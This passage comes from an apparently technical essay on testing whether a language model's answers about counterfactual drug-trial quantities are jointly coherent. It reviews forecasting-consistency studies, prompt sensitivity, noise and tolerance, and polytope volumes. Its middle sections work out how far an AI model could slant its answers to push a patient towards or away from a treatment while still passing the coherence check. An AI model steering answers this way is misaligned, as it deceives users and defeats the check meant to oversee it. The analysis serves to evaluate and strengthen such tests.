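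Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report a similar contrast in forecasts of political, economic and social events in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They tested three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and an event should never be more probable than something it implies. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of language model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one.

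Filbry and colleagues suggest that language models can apply the rules of probability but lack a shared representation that persists from one chat to the next. Simple arithmetic could also explain the single-dialogue result, because a model with its earlier answers in context can calculate a next answer that is consistent with them.

Grouping questions in one request doesn't always change the answers by more than noise does. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev was asked ten logically linked questions about each of 160 short texts, and exactly one of three labels applied to each text. Putting all ten questions in one request changed Jev's answers by 0.0116 on average, while repeating a request changed them by 0.0118.

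Asking each question in a separate session is the better test of whether one causal model could produce all the answers, because the AI model can't adjust one answer to match another. Every prompt then needs the same full description of the population, the trial and the survey. Otherwise the AI model may fill the gaps differently each time, and the answers will describe different populations. The tester can then run the whole list in a single session to see how much of the conflict between answers disappears.

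### Keep the wording fixed

Small changes to a prompt can create incoherence on their own. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B a count of how often past returns had fallen in each band, the distance shrank, but it grew considerably when they instead told the model to count the returns and use the proportions as starting estimates. Giving the company's name made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less so.

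They also inserted short personal notes that should have made no difference, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes increased incoherence, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from one note that the user felt optimistic and another that the user's gut feeling was a probability of around 70 per cent.

Even an informative note shouldn't make the answers conflict, because every session contained the same note. If good news about a company raises the chance of a gain, it should lower the chance of a loss by the same amount. The answers may conflict because the model shifts each one towards the figure of 70 per cent, and an event and its complement can't both have a probability near 0.7. A tester should therefore leave out any remark about the user's hopes, fears or guesses.

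Two phrases with the same meaning can also get different answers. Li and colleagues asked whether "the label is not X" and whether "the label is either Y or Z", which are equivalent when there are only three labels. The answers differed by 0.060 on average for Jev and by 0.106 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. The method of extracting a probability mattered even more. For Qwen, they first used the probability that its reply would begin with "yes", and then asked it to state a probability in writing. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. With the first method, the sum was off by 0.293 on average and tended to be too low. With the second, it was off by 0.122 and tended to be too high.

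For the drug, a complete question might read as follows:

> In a population, exactly 60 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took a drug, and exactly 40 per cent would recover if nobody took it. What share of all patients would recover with the drug but not without it? If you are unsure, average the values you consider possible, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Reply with a number from 0 to 1, to four decimal places.

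The question about harm should be identical except that it asks about patients who would recover "without the drug but not with it". The word "exactly" stops the AI model from allowing for sampling error in the trial. If the answers fail the test, the tester can ask the whole list of questions again in different words. A conflict that appears in both versions is less likely to be due to the phrasing.

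### Ask more than once

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so the tester needs to know how much of a mismatch is random. Li and colleagues estimated this by asking Jev every question twice. Let *g*₁ be the amount by which a pair of answers misses the required total on the first run, and *g*₂ the amount on the second. Their noise floor is the average of

|*g*₁ − *g*₂| / √2

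over all the pairs. The √2 is there because the difference between two noisy results is √2 times as variable as either one. A perfectly coherent model with the same random variation would miss by about this much.

Suppose an AI model answers 0.38 helped and 0.21 harmed on the first run, then 0.41 and 0.19 on the second. The trial requires a difference of 0.20, so the runs miss by −0.03 and +0.02. Dividing the 0.05 between these misses by √2 gives about 0.035, so noise could account for both of them. The averaged answers, 0.395 and 0.20, miss by only 0.005. (A real estimate would need many more than two runs of one pair.)

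Jev's noise floor was 0.013, but the sum of its answers to a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Averaging the two runs reduced this only to 0.063, so most of the error was systematic. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and the sum exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 items. On average, a single label got 0.38 instead of a third, and a choice of two labels got about 0.62 instead of two thirds. A drift towards 0.5, a mild version of the midpoint problem, would explain both errors, but Jev's answers to negated statements showed almost no such drift.

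Averaging also did little for Andrews and Sarkar, because 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical on all five runs.

An average can hide a serious conflict when an AI model switches between causal models. Suppose its answers come from Model A in half of its sessions (20 per cent helped, none harmed) and from Model C in the other half (60 per cent helped, 40 per cent harmed). The averages are 40 per cent helped and 20 per cent harmed, which pass the test. But a user who asks about help and harm in separate sessions may be told that the drug helps 60 per cent of patients and harms nobody. The tester should therefore report both the distance of the averaged list and the average distance of the lists from single runs.

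Repetition can also produce the probability itself. The tester could ask 16 times whether a particular patient would have recovered untreated and use the share of "yes" answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) warns that this share measures how much the output varies, which may not match what the language model believes. When probabilities obtained this way conflict, either the language model's beliefs are incoherent or the method mismeasures them.

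Matta and colleagues' results show how much the method of measuring confidence matters. They compared a language model's confidence in its answer to a two-step question with its confidence in the second step alone, after giving it the correct answer to the first. Confidence in the second step alone should never be lower. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking broke this rule on 31.0 per cent of questions when they measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, but on only 4.9 per cent when it stated its confidence as a number. They don't take the lower figure as a sign of coherence, because the stated numbers were nearly all close to certainty, which leaves little room for one to exceed another.

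### Decide how large a mismatch counts

Some mismatch will remain even with careful questions, so the tester has to decide how much to tolerate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with predictions of real events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They argue that a model should not be discarded for giving a candidate a 48 per cent chance on one run and 50 per cent on the next, so they measured the size of each inconsistency in two ways and set a threshold for failure.

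Their arbitrage metric, like a Dutch book, is the profit a trader can guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The difference is that the price moves as the trader buys or sells, which keeps the profit finite without a limit on the stakes. Moving an event's price from *p* to *p*′ earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. For an event with a stated probability of *p* and a complement with a stated probability of *q*, the guaranteed profit is

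−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, and earns about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues used this profit as the threshold, so any set of forecasts that yields 0.01 or more fails. The threshold corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110 per cent chance of winning the presidency. They acknowledge that they simply had to pick some value.

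The second measure, the frequentist metric, compares the forecasts with those of an imaginary forecaster who runs a single model of the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. This forecaster's answers vary by chance, so the metric measures how many standard deviations the real forecasts are from that model's average results. The threshold is again the result for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

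Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 have an incoherence distance of 0.05, since lowering each by 0.05 makes them add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have the same distance, but their arbitrage profit is about 0.057, nearly six times that of the first pair. The arbitrage metric penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily because moving from 1 to 6 per cent changes the odds much more than moving from 50 to 55 per cent.

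A tolerance of 0.05 would give mixed results on the earlier examples. The answers of 30 per cent helped and 30 per cent harmed have a distance of 0.10, so they would still fail. Answers of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 for PN, PS and PNS would pass, as they should, because they differ from a coherent list only by rounding. But the ten answers of 0.65 about five treatments have a distance of exactly 0.05, although no population could produce them. Answers of 20 per cent helped and 10 per cent harmed also have a distance of exactly 0.05, and a patient may care a great deal whether the drug harms one person in ten or nobody.

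The tester can set a better tolerance by measuring the noise in the case at hand. Rounding to two decimal places can't add more than 0.005 to the distance, because it moves each answer by at most that much. But some language models use far fewer values than the format allows. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen for written probabilities, 70 per cent of its 960 answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. The noise floor from repeated runs covers random variation. If the sum of these errors is well below 0.05, ten answers of 0.65 are a real failure. The tester should fix the tolerance before looking at the answers, to avoid the temptation to choose one that gives the desired verdict.

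If the questions concern real patients, the tester needs to account separately for sampling error in the trial. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 57 to 63 per cent with the drug and from 37 to 43 per cent without it. The tester can replace each trial equation with two inequalities that allow any rate in its interval. The share helped can then exceed the share harmed by 14 to 26 points, so an AI model whose answers put the difference at 17 points passes.

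### Whether incoherent forecasters are also inaccurate

Researchers can test whether incoherence in forecasts is a sign of error by waiting for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues did this with eight language models from 2024, each with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

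The table shows their results for the arbitrage metric. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and are now of historical interest. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Forecasts compared | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, website | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
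| P; not P | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P; a paraphrase of P | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P; something P implies | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P; Q; both; at least one | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P; Q; both | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P; Q; at least one | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P; Q without P; at least one | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P; Q given P; both | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P; Q given P; R given both; all three | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
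| P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Two of the checks with conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. Others were not very informative. On news questions, forecasters that did worse on the simplest check, which compares the probabilities of an event and its negation, were if anything more accurate. All ten checks together had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on website questions and 0.49 on news questions. The frequentist metric had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

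This link exists partly because stronger language models tend to be better at most tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the arbitrage metric. A consistent forecaster can also be useless. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the first, second and last checks in the table.

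Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between incoherence and accuracy among their 15 language models, which included several from 2026. Ranking the language models by average incoherence distance and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence separated them much more clearly, however. The average incoherence distance ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed reliably in incoherence but only 32 in accuracy. Some of the newer language models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would make their Brier scores look better than they should. These results all come from one kind of question, about rescaled stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that the ranking might change with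 a different prompt.

They also tested whether links between questions matter. When they showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks and added questions about both at once, the average distance rose by 0.0024, more than the whole distance in the main experiment. But adding questions can never lower the distance, so this increase alone is weak evidence that links matter. They then compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In the linked sets, four of the questions covered every way one stock's return could land in a particular band, so the four answers had to add up to the probability of that band. In the other sets, the four questions concerned different bands. The distance was 0.00097 higher on average for the linked sets, and a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021. These results support choosing questions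 that constrain one another, although the effects are small.

### Tests of counterfactual answers

None of these results measures how coherent language models are about counterfactuals. Researchers can't check whether incoherence goes with error in counterfactual answers, because nobody can compute a Brier score for a quantity like the share of patients a drug helps. It would also be risky to assume that the correlation found in forecasting carries over, because the most similar forecasting check was one of the weakest predictors of accuracy. That check, the last in the table, adds up weighted conditional probabilities, much as the identity that links PNS to PN and PS does.

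The forecasting tests are also less strict, because forecasts only have to agree with one another, whereas counterfactual answers must also fit the trial and any survey. However, Andrews and Sarkar showed that the method works before any outcome is known. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years ahead and found average distances of 0.0070 to 0.0080, more than three times the next-day average.

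Published tests of counterfactual answers measure other things. *Better Think Thrice* tests double counterfactual consistency. A language model answers a question, changes it, answers the changed question, then undoes the change and answers again. It passes if the first and last answers match. The experiments tested six fairly small open models on school and competition mathematics and short computer programs. On the school problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the paper attributes partly to memorised answers. On the programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were right.

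This checks whether two answers are equal, and doesn't fit several answers to one causal model. The score doesn't use the answer to the changed question, which is the only counterfactual one, so that answer could be wrong without affecting the result. In the drug example, this would mean asking for the recovery rate with the drug, without it, and with it again, then comparing only the first and third answers. In the standard version, the language model also gives all three answers in one response, so the first is in its context when it gives the last. Failures can also be misleading. In the failed examples that the paper examines, the language model had not undone its own change correctly, so its final answer was to a different question.

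*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on much broader questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 of these questions, on science, history and society. The models answer in essays, and another language model, GPT-5.4, turns each essay into a diagram of causes and effects. Half of the score is the share of causal links in the diagram that the essay properly supports. The other half comes from a marking scheme for each question, which checks, for example, whether the essay sticks to the premise and includes the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six language models tested, with 64.62 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 51.99. Among essays that scored below 60, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect, which appeared in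 about half of GPT-5.5's essays and 70 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

WhatIfBench doesn't test several answers against one causal model either. Each diagram comes from the essay under test, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't meant to be a correct causal model of the world. A language model could write one essay in which smartphones caused newspapers to decline and another in which newspapers would have declined just as fast without smartphones. Both essays could score well, because the benchmark never compares them.

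## Measure how much steering a pass still permits

A list of answers can be jointly coherent and still be steered. A tester who can't see the AI model's best estimates has nothing to compare the answers with. But the test limits which answers can appear together, and we can calculate how much freedom to steer that leaves.

### Why no admissible answer fails by itself

If a causal model compatible with the data gives a particular value for one question, it also gives an answer to every other question on the list. These answers are jointly coherent because they all come from one model. A test that accepts every coherent list must therefore accept at least one list containing that value.

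Let *m* be a causal model compatible with the data, and let *q*₁(*m*), …, *q*ₖ(*m*) be its answers to *k* questions. The joint set consists of the lists (*q*₁(*m*), …, *q*ₖ(*m*)) for all such models. The projection of the joint set onto question *i* is the set of values *q*ᵢ(*m*) across these models. These are exactly the values that question *i* could take when considered alone, so the smallest and largest of them are its sharp bounds. The joint set may therefore contain only a small part of the combinations that the separate bounds allow, even though its projection onto each question covers that question's full range.

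The proof works for any number of questions. If a tester asks a hundred questions about the same patients instead of three, the range of each single answer stays exactly as wide, though more data can narrow it.

Suppose the numbers in the drug example described a chemical and an illness instead. The probability of necessity (PN) is then the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. Under the "more probable than not" standard that Tian and Pearl discuss, a claimant needs a PN above 0.5. The test accepts both of the following lists.

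| | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| List 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The claimant loses under the first list and wins under the second. Both lists fit the trial and the survey exactly, so asking more questions about this population could not show that either PN, 0.4 or 0.9, is wrong.

The argument applies only to values that some causal model attains, and these don't always fill the range, as the example of two independent faults showed. It also requires that every question has an answer in every causal model, which fails if a question concerns a group that is empty in some of the models.

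Gresele and colleagues make a similar point about two causes of one outcome. The influence of each cause can take a range of values, but some pairs of values conflict. A conflict rules out the pair but neither of its values, because each is compatible with some other value for the other cause. The conflicts therefore narrow the range for one cause only if the influence of the other is already known.

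### Data that leave no room, or a great deal

For some questions, the data leave no room for steering. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, Mr A chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it. In a survey, half the people had taken the drug, and 2 in every 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who had not taken it.

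In the whole survey, 14 of every 1,000 people died without taking the drug. According to the trial, 14 of every 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug, so these people account for all of those deaths. Everyone who took the drug and died would therefore have survived without it. PN is exactly 1, and any lower answer fails regardless of the answers to the other questions.

The same figures permit much more steering in the case of Mr B, who survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it. His chance of dying if he takes it is a probability of sufficiency (PS), with death as the outcome, and could be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.1 per cent. An AI model could reassure him with a figure one fifteenth as large as the one it could use to frighten him, and either figure could pass.

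The certainty about Mr A is also fragile. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Unless the trial was enormous, a tester who allowed for its sampling error would have to accept almost any answer about him.

### Quantities that combine several answers

The test leaves each answer its full range, but it can restrict sums and differences of answers. For example, the drug's net benefit in the original trial is the share helped minus the share harmed. If each answer could vary separately within its own range, net benefit could range from −0.2 to 0.6, but coherence fixes it at 0.2.

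An AI model therefore can't use these two answers to make a drug that helps on average look harmful on average. This is a modest result, since a reader could have found the 0.2 by subtracting one recovery rate from the other.

Adding the two answers, the share of patients helped and the share harmed, gives the share for whom the drug makes any difference. This sum can range from 0.2 to 1 whether or not the answers have to be coherent. In coherent lists, the two shares rise and fall by the same amount, which changes their sum but not their difference.

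Decisions often depend on some other combination. Suppose a patient thinks that being harmed is *w* times as bad as being helped is good. The drug's value to this patient is

helped − *w* × harmed = 0.2 − (*w* − 1) × harmed.

If *w* is 2, the value runs from −0.2 to 0.2 in coherent lists, compared with −0.6 to 0.6 if the answers varied separately. The range is a third as wide, but it still includes zero, so an AI model could push this patient towards the drug or away from it. For a patient with *w* between 1 and 1.5, the value can't fall below zero in any coherent list. Above 1.5, the recommendation depends on where the AI model puts the share harmed within its range.

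The table collects these results and adds one for the three-treatment trial, in which *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of patients whose outcomes differ between A and B, B and C, and A and C.

| Quantity | If answers varied separately | In coherent lists |
|---|---|---|
| Share helped | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Helped plus harmed | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Helped minus harmed | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
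| Helped minus twice harmed | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Average of *x*, *y* and *z* | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |

With three treatments, the triangle inequalities limit how far an AI model can favour one treatment over another. For the doctor whose patient has already failed on A, the chance that B works is *x* and the chance that C works is *z*. Coherence requires *z* − *x* to be no more than *y*, the share of patients for whom B and C give different outcomes. If the AI model has put *y* at only 10 per cent, it can't make C look more than 10 points better than B. But it can remove that limit by giving a larger *y*, because every value of *y* is admissible too.

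### One shifted answer or a whole slanted list

The test treats partial and wholesale steering very differently. In partial steering, the AI model changes one answer and leaves the others at its best estimates. In wholesale steering, it takes every answer from the same slanted causal model.

Suppose the AI model's best estimate is Model B from the first table, in which the drug helps 30 per cent of patients and harms 10 per cent. If the AI model reports 50 per cent helped and still reports 10 per cent harmed, the list fails with an incoherence distance of 0.10. If it reports 50 per cent helped and 30 per cent harmed, the list passes, because a causal model with those shares fits the trial. In both cases, the answer about help is 20 percentage points above the best estimate.

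The same happens with PN. If the AI model's best estimates are those in List 1 and it changes only the PN from 0.4 to 0.9, the required PNS rises to 0.45 while the reported PNS stays at 0.30. The distance is 0.15/1.6, or about 0.09. List 2 also has a PN of 0.9, but its distance is zero.

An identity like this permits partial steering only within the tester's tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, the AI model in the first example could raise the share helped by 4 points without changing the share harmed and still pass, because the nearest coherent list can differ from each of the two answers by only 2 points.

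Inequalities leave more room for steering, and how much depends on the other answers. If *x* and *y* are both 0.1, *z* must lie between 0 and 0.2. If both are 0.3, *z* can go up to 0.6, so an AI model whose best estimate was 0.4 could report 0.6 and pass. If both are 0.5, they don't restrict *z*, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Wholesale steering has a drawback for the AI model when readers see the whole list. If the drug helps 60 per cent of patients, the list must also include harm to 40 per cent, which makes the drug less appealing. If *z* is 0.9, *x* + *y* must be at least 0.9, so B has to differ noticeably from at least one of the other two treatments, which might seem odd to a reader who knows something about B. This drawback disappears when someone asks only one question, because they see only one answer.

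### What share of all lists is coherent

We can also measure how much of the space of admissible lists the test rejects. Each answer runs from 0 to 1, so for three treatments the admissible lists fill a cube with sides of length 1. The coherent lists fill a tetrahedron inside it.

Each of the four inequalities slices one corner off the cube. The inequality *x* ≤ *y* + *z*, for example, removes the corner where *x* is 1 and the other two answers are 0. The piece removed is a pyramid with three perpendicular edges of length 1, so its volume is 1/6. The four pieces don't overlap, and the tetrahedron that remains has a volume of

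1 − 4/6 = 1/3.

The volume also measures partial steering. If someone picks *x* and *y* at random, the range left for *z* is 1/3 wide on average.

With four treatments there are six pairs, so the box has six dimensions. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (Avis, Devroye and Deza, 2026) gives the coherent share as 2/45, or about 4.4 per cent. We can check this figure by cutting up the coherent region. The region has eight corners, one for each way of dividing the four treatments into two groups that give a patient different outcomes (including the division that puts all four in one group). It splits into four simplices, the six-dimensional counterparts of tetrahedra, all of the same size. The volume of a simplex with one corner at the origin is the determinant of its other corners, ignoring the sign, divided by the factorial of the number of dimensions. Each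 simplex therefore has volume 8/720, or 1/90, and the four together make 2/45.

The next table uses volumes from Avis and colleagues for trials of up to seven treatments, each with a 50 per cent recovery rate. "Equivalent width" is just my name for a root of the volume. If each answer could vary separately, but only over this fraction of its range, the same share of lists would pass.

| Treatments | Answers | Coherent share of lists | Equivalent width per answer |
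|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.23% | 0.54 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0041% | 0.51 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.000025% | 0.49 |

The coherent share falls very quickly, but mostly because the number of answers grows. The equivalent width falls slowly. Avis and colleagues' formula for large numbers of treatments implies that the width eventually shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of treatments, so halving it takes about four times as many.

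The room for a single shifted answer may not shrink at all. Consider the five answers that remain when we leave out the pair C and D from a list about four treatments. They form two triangles, ABC and ABD, with the answer for A and B in common. If that answer is *s*, each triangle allows its other two answers an area of 2*s*(1 − *s*) out of 1. The coherent share for the five answers is therefore

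∫ 4*s*²(1 − *s*)² d*s* = 2/15, for *s* from 0 to 1.

When someone picks five of the six answers at random from all coherent combinations, the average width left for the sixth is 2/45 divided by 2/15, or 1/3, the same as with three treatments. The longer list rules out far more random answers, but on average it leaves as much room to shift one answer as the shorter list does.

The arrangement of the questions matters as much as their number. Avis and colleagues prove that a list of pairs without any closed loop has a coherent share of 1, as Vorob'ev's theorem implies. For a single loop of *n* treatments, the share is

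1 − 2ⁿ⁻¹/*n*!.

A patient's outcome must change an even number of times around a loop of treatments, because the loop ends where it began. With *n* treatments, this makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ corners of the box impossible, those with an odd number of changes. Each inequality cuts off one of these corners, removing a volume of 1/*n*!. Together, the inequalities remove two thirds of the box for three treatments, one third for four, and less than a twentieth for six.

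Here is what a tester gets for six questions in four different arrangements.

| Six questions about pairs | Coherent share |
|---|---|
| No loop | 100% |
| One loop of six treatments | 96% |
| Two triangles with one treatment in common | 11% |
| All pairs of four treatments | 4.4% |

The third figure is 1/3 × 1/3, because triangles that share only one treatment don't constrain each other.

### The extra room that cheaper tests leave

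These shares assume a complete test. A tester may prefer a faster one for long lists, but any incoherent list it accepts leaves more room for steering.

The simplest shortcut is to check only the groups of three treatments. This is enough for three or four treatments but not for five, and *Leggett-Garg inequalities and the geometry of the cut polytope* (2010) gives an example of the same gap in repeated physical measurements. Based on volumes reported by Avis and colleagues, about 4 per cent of the lists that pass the triangle checks are incoherent for five treatments, 16 per cent for six and 35 per cent for seven.

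Another shortcut converts each answer *x* into 1 − 2*x*, which is the correlation between the outcomes on two treatments when half the patients recover on each. The tester then checks whether these numbers could form a table of correlations, meaning that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The lists that pass form a rounded solid called the elliptope. Every coherent list passes, so any list that fails is incoherent, but many incoherent lists pass too. For three treatments, the test accepts 62 per cent of lists, although only 33 per cent are coherent, and for seven treatments it accepts about 53 times as many lists as are coherent.

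For small lists, the triangle checks are therefore much stricter. Avis and colleagues estimate that the order reverses at around 13 treatments. In very long lists, the equivalent width under the triangle checks settles somewhere between 0.33 and 0.50, while the width for coherent lists keeps falling towards zero.

### Why the coherent share isn't a detection rate

The figure of 2/45 means that the test rejects more than 95 per cent of lists drawn at random from the box. It does not measure the share of steered answers that the test catches, because steered answers are not drawn at random. If every answer follows one slanted causal model, the test catches none of the steering, whether the coherent share is a third or a millionth.

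In the drug example, the admissible pairs of answers about help and harm fill a square, and the coherent pairs lie on a line across it. A line has no area, so the coherent share of the square is zero, yet the AI model can still put the share helped anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. The zero also depends on the tester's tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.02, the line becomes a band that covers 19 per cent of the square.

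A pass is stronger evidence against random guessing when the coherent share is smaller. An AI model that draws its answers from a single causal model always passes, while one that picks each answer at random passes a third of the time with three treatments and 2 times in 45 with four. A pass therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a single causal model over random guessing by 3 with three treatments and by 22.5 with four. But it doesn't change the odds between an honest model and a slanted one, because both always pass.

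The share also varies widely between causal problems. Gresele and colleagues simulated pairs of studies, each measuring a different cause of the same outcome, and calculated how much of the space of possible models remained once the two studies had to fit together. They ran 1,000 random cases in each of two settings. The space shrank in at least 30 per cent of cases, sometimes by more than half, but in many others it hardly changed. It shrank more when the two causes together came closer to determining the outcome. A tester therefore can't assume that a new list of questions will be as restrictive as the triangles.

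### Is broad coherence hard without an accurate model?

A defender of the test might accept all this but reply that wholesale steering is difficult in practice. If the questions are many and varied, the easiest way to keep the answers coherent may be to have one accurate model of the world and report what it implies. Fluri and colleagues' hope of exposing dishonest answers rests on a similar assumption.

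Some evidence from forecasting supports this. Paleka and colleagues and Andrews and Sarkar found a link between coherence and accuracy. General improvements in models also seem to help less on harder checks. When Fluri and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2023, the share of large violations on questions about an event and its negation fell from 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9 per cent for GPT-4. On Bayes' rule, which links four forecasts, it fell only from 68.6 to 58.8 per cent.

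Attempts to fix one kind of inconsistency also did little to reduce the others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations involving negations fell to 2.9 per cent, but those involving paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and those involving Bayes' rule rose to 68.6 per cent. For GPT-3.5-turbo, however, violations of Bayes' rule became less common. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a language model's forecasts to remove conflicts among related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not on others.

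That last experiment also counts against the argument, because the adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the chosen checks but no more accurate than the originals. Andrews and Sarkar point out that even forecasts that are far from accurate can be perfectly coherent, such as those of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent, whatever events one asks about.

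Coherent behaviour doesn't always require a strong model, either. Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods in four kinds of decision. Economists use an index to measure how closely such choices fit some fixed set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that the choices involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which makes the test easier to pass. A model from the same family also made very inconsistent forecasts in Fluri and colleagues' tests, so coherence in one kind of task is weak evidence of coherence in another.

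The most serious objection is specific to counterfactual questions. In forecasting, an inaccurate model eventually makes wrong predictions. In the drug example, however, even a larger trial of the same kind couldn't distinguish Model A, in which the drug harms nobody, from Model C, in which it harms 40 per cent of patients. An AI model could understand every measured fact very well and still answer from either. So even if broad coherence required an accurate model of everything observable, an AI model could still steer its answers within the range the observations allow.

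The argument is more convincing about steering that varies from question to question. Suppose an AI model moves each number towards what the user seems to expect, as may have happened with the remark about a 70 per cent gut feeling. Users expect different things in different sessions, so separate sessions will tend to produce answers that no single causal model could give. The test has a good chance of catching this, provided the tester deliberately varies what users seem to expect, rather than keeping the wording neutral as one would when measuring ordinary incoherence.

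## Bring in outside evidence to narrow what remains

More evidence can narrow the range of a single answer, which asking more questions about the same patients can't do. An anchor is an answer or quantity fixed by evidence from outside the AI model. The trial and the survey already fix the recovery rates, and a study on a quite different subject may fix the share of patients harmed.

Suppose researchers study a gene and find that 40 per cent of patients carry it and that no carrier recovers, with or without the drug. (These figures are invented, like the trial's.) In the trial, 40 per cent of patients on the drug did not recover. The trial assigned the drug at random, so 40 per cent of the patients in that arm were carriers, and they account for all the failures. A patient harmed by the drug would recover only without it. Carriers don't recover either way, so the drug harms nobody. It therefore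 helps exactly 20 per cent of patients, and the probability of necessity (PN) is exactly one third. Before the gene study, an AI model could have put the share helped anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

Gresele and colleagues give a similar example in which a medicine raises the rate of fast recovery from 50 to 60 per cent. On that evidence alone, it might harm up to 40 per cent of patients. A study of a gene that 40 per cent of people carry then rules out any harm. The researchers suggest that people would take the medicine more willingly if they knew it couldn't harm them. But the same study also shows that the medicine helps only 10 per cent of patients, whereas the earlier evidence left open that it helped up to half.

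The gene study has to include carriers who took the drug. If doctors never prescribed it to carriers, the study would show only that carriers don't recover untreated, and the drug might still help them.

### Two studies inside one larger model

Gresele and colleagues combine two studies that cover different causes of the same outcome when no study includes both causes. They write down the causal models that fit each study on its own, then keep only the pairs, one model from each study, that fit inside a larger model containing both causes.

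For a pill and a gene, the larger model has 16 response types, one for each way recovery could depend on the two together. If we hold the gene fixed, each type becomes one of the four types for the pill. For example, a patient who recovers only with both is helped by the pill if they have the gene and never recovers if they don't. The pill-only model must therefore be an average over people with and without the gene, weighted by how common the gene is. The gene-only model is an average over people who do and don't take the pill.

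The earlier pill example is a special case of one that Gresele and colleagues work through. The recovery rate is 50 per cent with or without the pill. A share θ of patients have the gene, and nobody without it recovers. Let λ be the share who would not recover either way. It follows that the share who would recover either way is also λ, and that the remaining patients divide equally between those the pill helps and those it harms. The probability that changing whether a patient takes the pill would change the outcome is therefore 1 − 2λ, which Gresele and colleagues call the pill's counterfactual influence.

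With only the pill study, λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The gene study rules out the 12 response types in which a patient without the gene recovers. In the other four, patients without the gene, who make up 1 − θ of the population, never recover. So λ must be at least 1 − θ, and the influence can be at most 2θ − 1.

| Share with the gene (θ) | Range of λ | Largest influence of the pill |
|---|---|---|
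| Not studied | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.8 |
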